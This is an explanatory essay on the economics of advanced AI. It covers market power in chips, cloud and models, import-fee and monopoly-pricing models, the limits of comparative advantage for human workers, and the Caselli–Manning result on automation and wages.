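Suppose an AI task uses up chips that cost $2 to make, plus $1 of electricity and building costs. With competition in every layer of the supply chain, the customer would pay about $3. If the chip designer charges four times its cost, the chips cost $8 and the customer pays $9. That is three times the competitive price, even if model developers compete until they make no profit. If rival chips then became available, the saving would reach the customer only if data center owners and model developers kept competing, since otherwise one of them could keep it.

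The cloud layer is somewhere in between. According to figures cited by the OECD, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. The large cloud companies have reasons to weaken Nvidia's position. Google already makes its own AI chips, and Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that Amazon and Microsoft were designing theirs. High margins attract such competitors, but chip factories take years to build.

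Companies are also spreading across layers. Google makes chips, rents out computing time, trains models and puts them into its email and office software. Nvidia offers its own models and has announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Korinek and Vipra point out that such integration can lower prices. When a chip company and a cloud company each add a markup, the final price may be higher than a single merged firm would charge. But an integrated firm could also withhold chips, data or computing time from companies that compete with its own models, or sell to them on worse terms.

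Market power could also build up among the businesses that use AI, though the evidence is still thin. *Competition in the age of AI* (Calligaris and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between adopting older, non-generative AI and gaining market power. Patenting AI inventions, however, was associated with faster growth in markups. This is consistent with rents going more to a technology's developers than to its users, although the correlation can't show which caused which.

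### When the strongest models are not for sale

All the evidence so far concerns models that companies sell or give away, but in November 2026 the news site Axios reported that companies might keep their strongest models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, reports that more than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. According to Faisal (2026), writing for the technology news site Paktechstan, Axios said staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan.

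These options would affect buyers very differently. If the leading labs stopped training, their rivals could catch up, and the price of existing abilities would probably keep falling. If the labs kept their best models for their own use, price competition would continue only for older models and would not spread the gains from the best ones.

A lab could still sell what a private model produces, such as software or a drug design. Buyers would gain something, but the price would depend on the cost of the next-best alternative, as in the earlier example, where the sole owner charged just under his rivals' cost. This weakens Andreessen's argument that owners of a technology do best by selling it to everyone. That argument holds for a company that can't use the technology well in thousands of trades at once, but a company with AGI might be able to.

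Keeping models private would also slow imitation. Developers can use distillation to train a smaller model to emulate a larger one's answers, but only if they have access to those answers. Meanwhile, the lab could keep using its private model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could counter the feedback loop by ensuring that outsiders quickly get the leaders' most capable tools. They add that safety may limit how far such a policy can go, and the policy would not help if a model were too dangerous to release.

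One or two labs could not hold back the gains indefinitely, because a competitor that believed its own model was safe, or didn't much care, could release one of similar strength. Limiting access could cause a different problem, since the labs would have to choose who gets it. The OECD notes that selective access to the most capable models can favor large companies in fields such as finance and cybersecurity.

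### A country that imports its AI

If suppliers gain market power, the harm depends partly on where their profits go. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports AI as an input, like oil, and vary the foreign supplier from a competitive industry to a monopolist. They argue that the model also roughly describes a country whose own AI companies make large profits that never circulate widely at home.

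The model country has two sectors, for example customer support and care work, and neither exports. Many support firms compete, each with a slightly different service. Before AI, they employ skilled and unskilled workers. A firm that adopts AI needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones, so the unskilled workers all move into care, where their wages fall because each extra worker adds less than the one before.

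The foreign supplier can charge the support firms in two ways, and the money from both goes abroad. A usage fee, like a price per token, applies to every unit the firms produce, so it raises the cost of each unit. An access fee, like an annual license, is a fixed sum that each firm pays to use the AI at all. This makes running a business more expensive, so fewer firms survive and customers have less choice.

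Athey and Scott Morton show that the country's real income with AI, relative to its real income without it, is the product of three terms:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

W is real income, m is the cost of producing one unit of support, and Y is national income measured against the price of care. The subscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. α is the share of household spending that goes to support. F is a fixed cost that each support firm pays at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms. The first term is the gain from cheaper production, the second is the loss of variety, and the third is the change in income.

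Suppose α = 0.5, σ = 3, AI halves the unit cost, the access fee equals F and national income falls by 20%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from solving the model. The three terms are about 1.41, 0.84 and 0.76, and their product is 0.90. The country is 10% poorer, even though support costs half as much to produce. With the same fall in income but no access fee, it would be 7% richer.

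The paper's most striking result is a "double harm" to displaced workers, whose wages fall when AI arrives and then buy even less when the AI supplier raises its usage fee. In this model, a firm either adopts AI completely or doesn't adopt it. A small increase in the fee leaves AI cheaper than the old method, so nobody gets a job back, but support becomes more expensive for everyone. The usual result for a technology that replaces workers is that a higher price helps them, because firms go back to hiring people.

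The result holds only if households spend a large enough fraction of their income on support and care does not rely too heavily on unskilled workers. It also depends on how care providers combine skilled and unskilled workers. A higher fee lowers the real wages of both groups if providers can easily substitute one for the other, but if they need the two in nearly fixed proportions, it can leave unskilled workers slightly better off by sending some skilled workers back into care, where the two groups work together.

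The model also explains why a government would need to regulate both fees. The supplier can raise its fees until firms are just willing to use AI, and what they will tolerate depends on the two fees together. The highest usage fee that a firm will pay is

p = m′ × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

where m′ is what a unit would cost the firm to produce without AI and s is the cost of the skilled labor that it needs even with AI. Suppose that m′ is $20, s is $5, F is $100 and σ is again 3. With no access fee, the supplier can charge $15 a unit. If the government caps the usage fee at $5, firms would gladly go on using AI, and the supplier can impose an access fee of up to $300 before any of them would rather do without it.

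In that case the cost of a unit falls from $20 to $10, but each firm's fixed costs rise from $100 to $400, so the same total spending supports only a quarter as many firms. In the model, customers value variety enough that having fewer firms exactly offsets the benefit of the lower unit cost, and the cap leaves them no better off. This example holds wages and national income constant, which the full model doesn't. A limit on the access fee alone would also fail, because the supplier could raise the usage fee.

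m′ also falls when AI arrives, because displaced workers will accept lower pay. Cheap labor therefore limits what the monopolist can charge, which is an unhappy form of protection for the workers concerned.

Athey and Scott Morton present their economic model as the start of a research program and don't estimate it from data. Its main case assumes a single supplier, but several labs now compete to sell AI models, so it fits chips better than AI models. The analysis matters most for countries that produce neither.

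### How a company with market power might set its price

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their investors. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, ask what price such a company should charge if it has a monopoly on an AI that can do a certain kind of work. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

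They start from Lerner's rule, a standard result about monopoly prices, and add one term:

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, so the left side is the fraction of the price that exceeds marginal cost. ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. M represents the company's motives. It equals 1 for a company that cares only about profit, which gives the ordinary rule. In that case, if ε is 3, a third of the price is above marginal cost, so something that costs $10 to supply sells for $15. With the same ε, the price is $10 if M is 0, $12 if M is 0.5, and $20 if M is 1.5.

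M has four parts. The profit motive contributes 1. Concern for the public's total welfare subtracts μ, because a price above cost keeps out buyers who would have gained from the AI. Concern about inequality adds to M if the AI competes with poorer households and subtracts if it competes with richer ones. Concern for job stability always adds to M, because a higher price for AI slows the fall in wages. The last two parts shrink as people use more AI, because selling 1% more of a widely used AI brings large gains to buyers but does limited extra damage to wages.

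Lehr and Restrepo then apply the formula to 525 American occupations. For each, they assume that an AI does the work at half the cost of a person and that workers leave the occupation at 4% a year. They also assume that the company gives total welfare half the weight of profit, so it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The table shows the markup over cost, (P − MC)/MC.

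| What the company values | Markup at the start | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and job stability | above 32%, most for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and job stability | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |

The company that cares only about profit raises its markup over time because people leave the occupation and stop competing with its AI. The company that also values job stability sets a higher markup at first, to give workers time to move, and ends up at the same markup once they have left.

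Concern about inequality has surprisingly little effect on the price of AI. Lehr and Restrepo explain this with the example of cashiers, who are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States but live in households that are, on average, at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so protecting low-paid jobs does little for them. Even when Lehr and Restrepo made the concern ten times stronger, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers rose by only about one percentage point.

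They conclude that a company with market power does the most good by not using it, except perhaps in the first few years. They also oppose special taxes on AI where a monopoly already keeps its price high, because the taxes would protect workers only a little more and consumers would pay for it. The conclusion weakens as competition increases. If rivals have already pushed the price close to cost, a further cut adds little to total welfare, and concern about jobs becomes the main reason to depart from the market price.

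The two papers reach different conclusions about whether expensive AI protects workers. Lehr and Restrepo assume that people keep doing the same work as the AI and sell it at the same price, so a markup on AI also keeps their wages up. Athey and Scott Morton assume that the displaced workers have already left the sector, so a markup only raises the prices they pay. The first assumption seems closer to a trade such as translation while people and machines still share the work, and the second to a call center that has replaced its whole staff.

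In both models, people who lose one kind of work can find another. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the job-stability motive fades because workers eventually move to occupations that the AI doesn't affect. In Athey and Scott Morton's, displaced workers all find jobs in the other sector, though at lower pay. If AI could do those jobs too, we couldn't use either model to predict what the workers would earn.

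## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee workers

If AI can do every job better than people, the main reason to expect people to still have paid work comes from international trade theory. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently. Some writers apply his result to people and machines and argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs after AGI.

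### Ricardo's principle

A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it makes more of that good per hour than another producer does. Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up to make the good. If a person and an AI system can each either cook or translate, the person has a comparative advantage in cooking when they give up less translation per meal than the AI system does.

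| | Meals per hour | Pages per hour | Opportunity cost of a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | half a page |
| AI | 50 | 1,000 | 20 pages |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But it gives up 20 pages of translation for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a page, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking. The AI has the comparative advantage in translation because it gives up only a twentieth of a meal for each page, while the person gives up two meals.

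Ricardo's principle is that when opportunity costs differ in this way, the person and the AI can produce more in total by specializing, and both sides can gain from trade at some prices. The person takes an hour to cook two meals, and could have translated one page in that time. The AI would take 2.4 minutes to cook them, and could translate 40 pages in that time. If she sells the two meals for between 1 and 40 pages of translation, both she and the AI's owner gain.

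The principle doesn't determine where in this very wide range the price will fall. Hourly wages of 2 pages and 39 pages are both consistent with it. The principle also wouldn't apply if the AI were better by the same factor at everything, because opportunity costs would be equal and nobody would have a comparative advantage. Albrecht points out that this is what it would mean for AI to be a perfect substitute for labor.

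### The case for plentiful, well-paid work

The best-known argument of this kind is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), who accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He starts with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because his hours are limited and typing would take time away from deals. Smith argues that AI has a similar limit because it runs on compute, and the world's supply is finite at any moment, while people don't need compute to work.

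Every use of AI therefore has an opportunity cost. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that if AI makes society extremely rich, people will spend freely on whatever humans still do, and he imagines $300 haircuts and $2,000 doctor's appointments.

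The argument holds only if compute stays scarce, AI has much more valuable uses than the jobs people want, and customers accept human work in place of AI's. People must also be able to do their jobs without competing with AI for other resources, such as land or energy.

### What a cook could earn

Suppose first that meals take only labor to make, and that anyone can rent unlimited AI for $1 an hour. The AI cooks 50 meals an hour, so competition lowers the price of a meal to 2 cents. The person, who cooks two meals an hour, now earns 4 cents an hour. That still buys two meals, or 40 translated pages, when she could have translated only one page herself in that hour. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks, her hourly wage falls to 0.4 cents but buys the same things. In this economy, AI can't leave her with less than she had before, because she can still cook her own two meals.

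Now suppose compute is scarce and an hour of AI time fetches $500 in other work. A meal cooked by AI costs $10, so she can charge up to $10 a meal and earn up to $20 an hour. Her pay buys no more meals or translated pages than before, because those prices have risen too, but it buys more of the things whose price doesn't depend on AI. If her rent is $1,250 a month in both cases, she can cover it with 62.5 hours of work at $20 an hour, compared with more than 31,000 hours at 4 cents. She may earn less than $20 if enough people who have lost other jobs take up cooking, because competition among them would push the price of a meal below $10.

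Both cases assume that hiring her costs nothing beyond her pay. Her hour in the kitchen saves 2.4 minutes of AI time. If the AI has to spend three minutes instructing her and checking the food, its owner is better off without her even if she works for free. With an AI ten times as fast, her hour saves 14 seconds. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, Steve Newman objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from its original setting. The assumption that hiring costs nothing beyond pay is probably one of them.

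### Whether scarce compute protects wages

Lower quality can hurt a worker more than lower speed. The cook's meals are as good as the AI's, so she can always sell them at the same price, but Smith's human doctor offers a worse service than the AI. Suppose a patient wants only one appointment, and values the AI's at $1,000 and the human's at $200. If the AI appointment costs $2,000, she will pay the human up to $200. If it costs $900, buying it would leave her $100 better off, so the human has to charge less than $100 to keep her. If it costs $800, buying it would leave her $200 better off, so the human can't charge anything.

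In reply to the objection that compute will become cheap, Smith argues that comparative advantage will still matter however abundant compute becomes, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and this raises the value of AI's best uses. That could happen, but it isn't guaranteed, because demand for those uses would have to grow at least as fast as the supply of AI.

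So far the evidence is mixed. Chips are scarce: in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for them as still outstripping supply. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance, measured on five benchmarks of math, science and games, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $2,000 appointment would cost less than $800 within five months. The price of an hour on a chip can stay high while the price of a particular job falls sharply, because the job takes less and less chip time.

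Workers also compete with the cheapest model that can do their job, which may not be the best one. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. If an efficient model can do bookkeeping, a shortage of chips for frontier models won't do much to support bookkeepers' pay.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool to demonstrate comparative advantage. It divides work between ten people and ten AIs, and the people end up making furniture and crafts and giving therapy. In *Comparative Advantage and AI*, Simon Lermen objects that the number of AIs isn't fixed, since their owners can run as many as they have chips for. He thinks this "massively breaks" the argument, which goes too far, because the cook kept her two meals even with unlimited AI. But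 fixing the number of AIs does leave out the possibility that they will multiply until they take up resources that people need. Krier has attached caveats to the tool, and told Lermen that he doesn't think comparative advantage alone will make AI development go well.

As Lermen says, people still have an absolute advantage at some tasks, which keeps them employed, so today's job market doesn't test either man's view. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

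### When people and machines need the same resources

Real meals need ingredients, fuel and a kitchen, and AI's owners may want the land and energy for something else. An example from an online forum shows how much this matters. A man owns nothing but his labor and needs one unit of raw material a day to stay alive. In an hour, he can turn one unit into either 1 paperclip or 2 staples. Anyone can build an AI with one unit and maintain it with one unit a day. In an hour, the AI can turn one unit into either 3 paperclips or 3 staples. The man has a comparative advantage in staples because he gives up half a paperclip to make each one, while the AI gives up a whole paperclip.

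The man still can't earn a living. Suppose the AI runs day and night, using 25 units of material a day (24 for its products and one for upkeep) to make 72 staples. Leaving aside the small cost of building the AI, competition pushes the price of a staple down to 25/72 of a unit, or about 0.35. The man's two staples sell for about 0.69 units, less than the one unit of material he used to make them, so an employer would lose money on him even if he worked for nothing.

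Now suppose he learns to get three staples out of each unit, as the AI does. His work then adds 1/24 of a unit per hour, the same as the AI's hourly upkeep. In an eight-hour day he earns a third of a unit, but he needs a whole one, so he starves even though he has a job.

Ricardo's model leaves out the conditions that ruin this man. It treats labor as the only input and keeps each country's resources at home. English farmland can't move to Portugal even if the Portuguese would use it better, but the raw material here goes to whoever gets the most out of it. The model also fixes the number of workers on each side, while here the unit of material that would feed the man for a day could maintain another AI instead. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concludes that people in this position would have a comparative advantage "only in theory". The model also assumes that both sides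 could get by without trading. The man can't, because he has no material of his own. If he owned one unit a day, he could live without a job.

Smith recognizes that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy, a scarce resource that people and AI both need, until ordinary people couldn't afford food. His precedents include the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. He has two reasons for hope. Governments would probably limit or tax AI's use of energy before they let people starve, and chips are very hard to make. Energy prices have changed little, but according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. As long as the supply of chips limits how much AI can run, AI's owners can't use everyone's electricity to run more of it.

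When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs for everyone were possible, not guaranteed. He also read the essay as an argument for laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

Ricardo's principle proves that some trade can benefit both sides, as long as neither side's work uses up something the other could use better. It doesn't guarantee a living wage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* presents a formal model of such a fall and calls the principle fully compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, is more sympathetic to the idea that some work will remain because leaving people idle would be wasteful, but he also finds no economic law that would keep everyone in well-paid work. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*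 adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the gains.

Comparative advantage can also move from one task to another faster than people can retrain. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until compute becomes too valuable to use for it. Human doctors would then be in demand again, but medical schools would have deteriorated.

### Whether people could go the way of horses

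The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with horses, which machines replaced almost completely. Before that, new technology had long created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railway competition cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and goods had to get to and from the stations. Horse numbers fell after the internal combustion engine arrived. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) reports that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and three million horses in 1960.

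Comparative advantage didn't save horses from being replaced by tractors. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* compares a horse that can plow 1 acre or haul a ton of goods 5 miles in a day with a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul the ton 50 miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. If it plows one acre, the tractor has time to haul a ton another 10 miles. But if that extra haulage earns the farmer less than the horse costs to keep, he is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but that wasn't enough to keep horses in work.

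In *What About the Horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people are in a better position than horses were. One of his reasons is that engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. But the tractor's lead in the earlier example also varies, from five times better than the horse at plowing to ten times better at hauling, so a varying lead isn't enough to protect workers. Tabarrok's stronger point is that people can use new machines. A farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor, so he produces far more food and can make a living even though food is cheap. This will help people after AGI only if a person with a machine adds something that an AI with the same machine wouldn't.

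People can also own property and vote, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but they also expect most people to be much better off, because wages are only one source of income. This is a serious reply to the fear of poverty, but if wages collapse, people's living standards will depend on who owns the machines or receives a share of the income from them.

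People whom AI's owners had no reason to hire could still work for each other. A cook could feed a barber in exchange for haircuts, much as happens now. Horses had no such option when engines replaced them. In principle, such trade puts a floor under living standards, since people could go on producing what they produce today if they kept enough farmland, fuel and materials.

Some customers will prefer a person to a machine. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason human work won't disappear soon, and give sport, theater, teaching and therapy as examples. Susskind notes that long after computers had overtaken the best human players, chess was more popular than it had been for decades. He also expects some people to insist on a human judge or doctor for moral reasons, even if a machine would do the job better.

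Horses kept work of this kind too, in racing and pony rides, but not enough to employ most of them, so the size of the demand matters. In *You are not a horse* (2026), published on his site Economic Forces, Albrecht supposes that 15% of spending still goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades, and that 30% of that money pays for human work. Labor would then receive at least 4.5% of all income. If labor's share fell to 4.5% from 60%, output would have to grow more than 13-fold before total wages rose. Albrecht defines the horse outcome as no demand for human labor at all, which is easy to argue against because even horses still have some work.

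The evidence on tastes so far supports Albrecht. As countries have grown richer, their people have spent a larger share of their income on services, which employ a lot of labor. Albrecht also cites experiments in which people learned that others would be unable to buy the same artwork. This exclusivity raised the artwork's value by 44% if a person had made it and by 21% if AI had.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that such tastes will protect labor in the long run. Albrecht reports his analogy to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market but fell below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. AI could keep inventing things to spend money on, and the share of spending that goes to human services might shrink in the same way. The taste for human work may also weaken as machines improve. Susskind doubts that patients will insist on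 a human diagnosis no matter how much better machines become, and thinks people may even come to prefer some art because an AI made it.

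## When new technology must raise the average wage

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people would earn, but the strongest formal result on the optimistic side does concern pay. In *Robot Arithmetic*, the economists Caselli and Manning (2019) show that under fairly standard assumptions, better technology raises the average real wage, whether it helps workers or replaces them. An earlier working paper with the same main title, Caselli and Manning (2017), contains the full proofs. According to the economics blog Digitopoly, the central idea goes back to Herbert Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which Caselli and Manning hadn't come across when they wrote their paper.

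The result depends on four assumptions.

1. Firms compete, so the price of a good equals what it costs to make.
2. Production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.
3. Labor is the only input in fixed supply. Firms can always make or buy more of everything else.
4. Savers supply as much capital as firms want at a given interest rate.

Caselli and Manning compare two economies in their long-run state, one with better technology than the other. They don't describe how an economy adjusts to the better technology, or how long that takes.

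### The argument with one good

In a hypothetical economy with a single good, people can either consume the good or use it as capital. It sells for $1 a unit. Using a unit of capital for a year costs 10 cents, 5 cents for interest and 5 cents for wear. Producing one unit of output a year takes 0.03 hours of work and 4 units of capital. Capital therefore costs 40 cents per unit of output, which leaves 60 cents for labor, or a wage of $20 an hour.

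Someone then invents a method that takes only 0.02 hours of work but needs 5 units of capital. At the old wage, a unit of output costs 40 cents in labor and 50 cents in capital, so a firm that uses the new method makes a profit of 10 cents. Firms try to expand to earn more of this profit, but no more workers are available, so they bid up the wage. They don't bid up the cost of capital, because savers supply as much as firms want at 5%. The wage stops rising at $25, when a unit of output again costs $1 to make.

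Machines have replaced a third of the labor in each unit, and pay has risen by a quarter. An invention that improves the machines instead also raises pay. If the old method needed 3 units of capital rather than 4, with the same labor, the wage would rise to $23.33.

The wage can't fall in this economy because firms can ignore an invention and keep using the old method. If the wage dropped to $19, the old method would make a profit, and firms would compete for workers until the wage was at least $20 again. *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning's slides for a talk on the paper, puts the idea more simply, saying that the gains go to the fixed factor, which is labor.

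### A higher wage and a smaller share

In the example, the wage rises by 25% but output per hour rises by 50%, so labor's share of income falls from 60% to 50%. The theorem is only about the level of wages, so it addresses the fear that automation will make the average worker poorer, but most of the income could still go to owners.

Larger models show the same pattern. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union with capital freely available at a fixed price. In its main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. Wages rise by 2.8%, while the economy grows by 12% and capital income by 23%.

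Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a falling labor share has helped American workers. They estimate that the fall accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. The direction of the argument is sound, but the numbers are less reliable. Their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the estimates change, and may even change sign, if one measures capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

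### Many goods and many kinds of worker

With many goods, Caselli and Manning need one more condition. The average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Better technology increases output, and somebody must receive the increase. New machines earn only what they add to output. The owners of existing machines gain only if those machines become more valuable, which can't happen if new ones don't become more expensive. Workers as a group must therefore gain.

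Caselli and Manning cite data showing that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. For AI, the relevant price is the price of a given amount of useful work from a chip, and it has been falling fast.

They also construct a case in which the condition fails and the average wage falls. Suppose an economy has 100 machines. Eighty make consumer goods, and the other 20 together make 5 new machines a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. Workers are specialized and can't switch sectors. An invention then makes the consumer-goods sector 10% more productive and raises the yearly output an extra machine would add there from $4 to $9. With interest and wear at 5% each, a machine is worth ten times its yearly earnings. The amounts in the table are illustrative, and the price of consumer goods stays the same throughout.

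| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output of consumer goods | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Price of a machine | $40 | $90 |
| Wages in consumer goods | $680 | $380 |
| Wages of machine makers | $120 | $270 |
| Owners' income after replacing worn-out machines | $200 | $450 |

Total wages fall from $800 to $650. Machines have become so valuable that their owners gain more than the economy as a whole does, and nobody can make more machines because the number of machine makers is fixed. The case resembles a world in which AI makes chips far more valuable and only a few people know how to produce them, though Caselli and Manning don't present it as realistic.

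The machine makers in the table do very well, which illustrates another of Caselli and Manning's results, that new technology must raise the real wage of at least one kind of worker, whatever happens to the price of machines. But the workers who gain may be a small minority, and some people may be unable to get hired at any wage.

The guarantee becomes much stronger if people can change occupation freely. Workers who make consumer goods would then retrain as machine makers until the remaining pay gaps only made up for longer training or less pleasant work. All wages would rise or fall together, and since at least one has to rise, they all would.

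Manning has some evidence that people do change occupations, given time. He compared American occupations between 1980 and 2012 and found huge changes in employment but only modest changes in relative pay. An extra 10% growth in an occupation's employment came with at most about 0.5% extra growth in its pay. He calls this evidence suggestive, not definitive. It also covers 32 years, long enough for young people to avoid a declining trade and for older workers to retire from it. That kind of adjustment does little for a 50-year-old translator whose work disappears in three years. In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) treat the ease of changing occupation as one of three forces that determine how technology changes pay across occupations. The other two are how easily machines replace workers within an occupation and how strongly demand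 responds to the price of what the occupation produces.

Slow or costly moves between occupations can therefore lower some people's wages, possibly most people's, but not the average wage as long as investment goods are getting cheaper. If investment goods become more expensive, such moves can lower the average too. The fall in the table happens only if consumer-goods workers can't become machine makers.

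### If capital becomes more expensive

The assumption of a fixed interest rate matters most. In the one-good example, the wage is whatever remains after paying for capital, and the new method uses a lot of capital.

| Interest rate | Capital cost per unit | Left for labor | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 cents | 50 cents | $25.00 |
| 6% | 55 cents | 45 cents | $22.50 |
| 7% | 60 cents | 40 cents | $20.00 |
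| 8% | 65 cents | 35 cents | $17.50 |

If the invention raises the interest rate from 5% to 7%, workers gain nothing, and at 8% they are worse off than before. Returning to the old method would not restore their wage, because that method needs capital too, and at 8% a firm using it could pay only $16.

The factor price frontier is the set of combinations of wages and returns on capital that firms can afford. As *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) explains, an economy moves along this frontier toward higher wages and lower returns as it accumulates capital relative to labor. A new production method can't move the frontier inward, because firms can keep using the old one. But it can raise demand for capital so much that the economy moves along the frontier toward lower wages and higher returns.

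Simon saw this exception in 1965. Caselli and Manning mention it too but consider it hypothetical, because they see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply one. In their model, families build up fortunes and every so often lose or spend them, so other families must always be saving from scratch. They save enough only if the return is high enough:

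r = ρ + pσα

Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, p is the rate at which families lose their fortunes, σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is zero, the return always equals ρ and Caselli and Manning's assumption holds. If p is above zero, automation raises α, which raises the return, and the owners of capital take part of the gain.

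Moll and colleagues also show how the gain is split between workers and owners of capital. The percentage gain in productivity equals labor's share of income times the percentage rise in the average wage, plus capital's share times the percentage rise in the cost of capital. Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5% and capital's share is 34.5%. If the cost of capital rises by 10%, or about one percentage point, owners gain 3.45% of income. That is more than the whole 2.5% gain, so the average wage has to fall by about 1.5%.

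In a simulation of the automation of American jobs since 1980, long-run output rises by 11%, the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and the average wage falls by about 1%. With a fixed return, the same automation would have raised the average wage. So dropping the assumption of a fixed return can reverse the result, although the fall in wages is small here and depends on automation raising productivity only a little. If AI cut costs much more, workers would still gain a lot even if the return rose by the same amount.

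In the short run the fall could be larger, because chip factories and power plants take time to build. Bastani and colleagues reran their main scenario with total capital fixed. Firms competed for the existing machines, which cut the saving from automating a task from 20% to 3 or 4%. Wages fell by 9 to 10%, compared with a 2.8% rise when capital was freely available. The mix of capital also matters. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), adding AI that substitutes perfectly for workers lowers the wage if the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. Manning points out that in cases like these workers suffer from too little investment, not too much. This weakens the case for trying to protect wages by discouraging the construction of data centers.

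### Interest rates under very fast growth

Very fast growth could also raise interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the standard formula, the interest rate is ρ + σg, where g is the growth rate. If ρ is 3% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 4% a year raises the interest rate from 5% to 7%. That increase would be enough to cancel the wage gain in the example.

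But the example has only one invention, while an economy that keeps growing at 4% has a steady supply of them. Once the interest rate stops rising, the theorem applies again at the new rate, and each further improvement raises the wage. Fast growth is therefore more likely to lower the wage temporarily than permanently, at least while the supply of labor is fixed. The wage could fall early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argues that households may change how much they save years before the technology arrives. If they do, capital could become expensive before there is any extra output to pay for it.

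At 30% growth, the formula gives an interest rate of 33%. Neither method in the example could then cover its costs, because five units of capital per $1 of output would cost $1.90. An economy could grow that fast only if its machines produced far more relative to their cost, but such machines would also reduce the amount of capital firms had to pay for. The formula alone can't show whether that reduction would outweigh the higher interest rate.

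Some economists doubt that interest rates would rise. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, but the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A company that builds data centers has to compensate investors for risk, so its capital could become more expensive even while governments borrowed almost for free. A smaller gap between these returns has already opened. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealth as a whole has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, a period in which yields on US government bonds fell.

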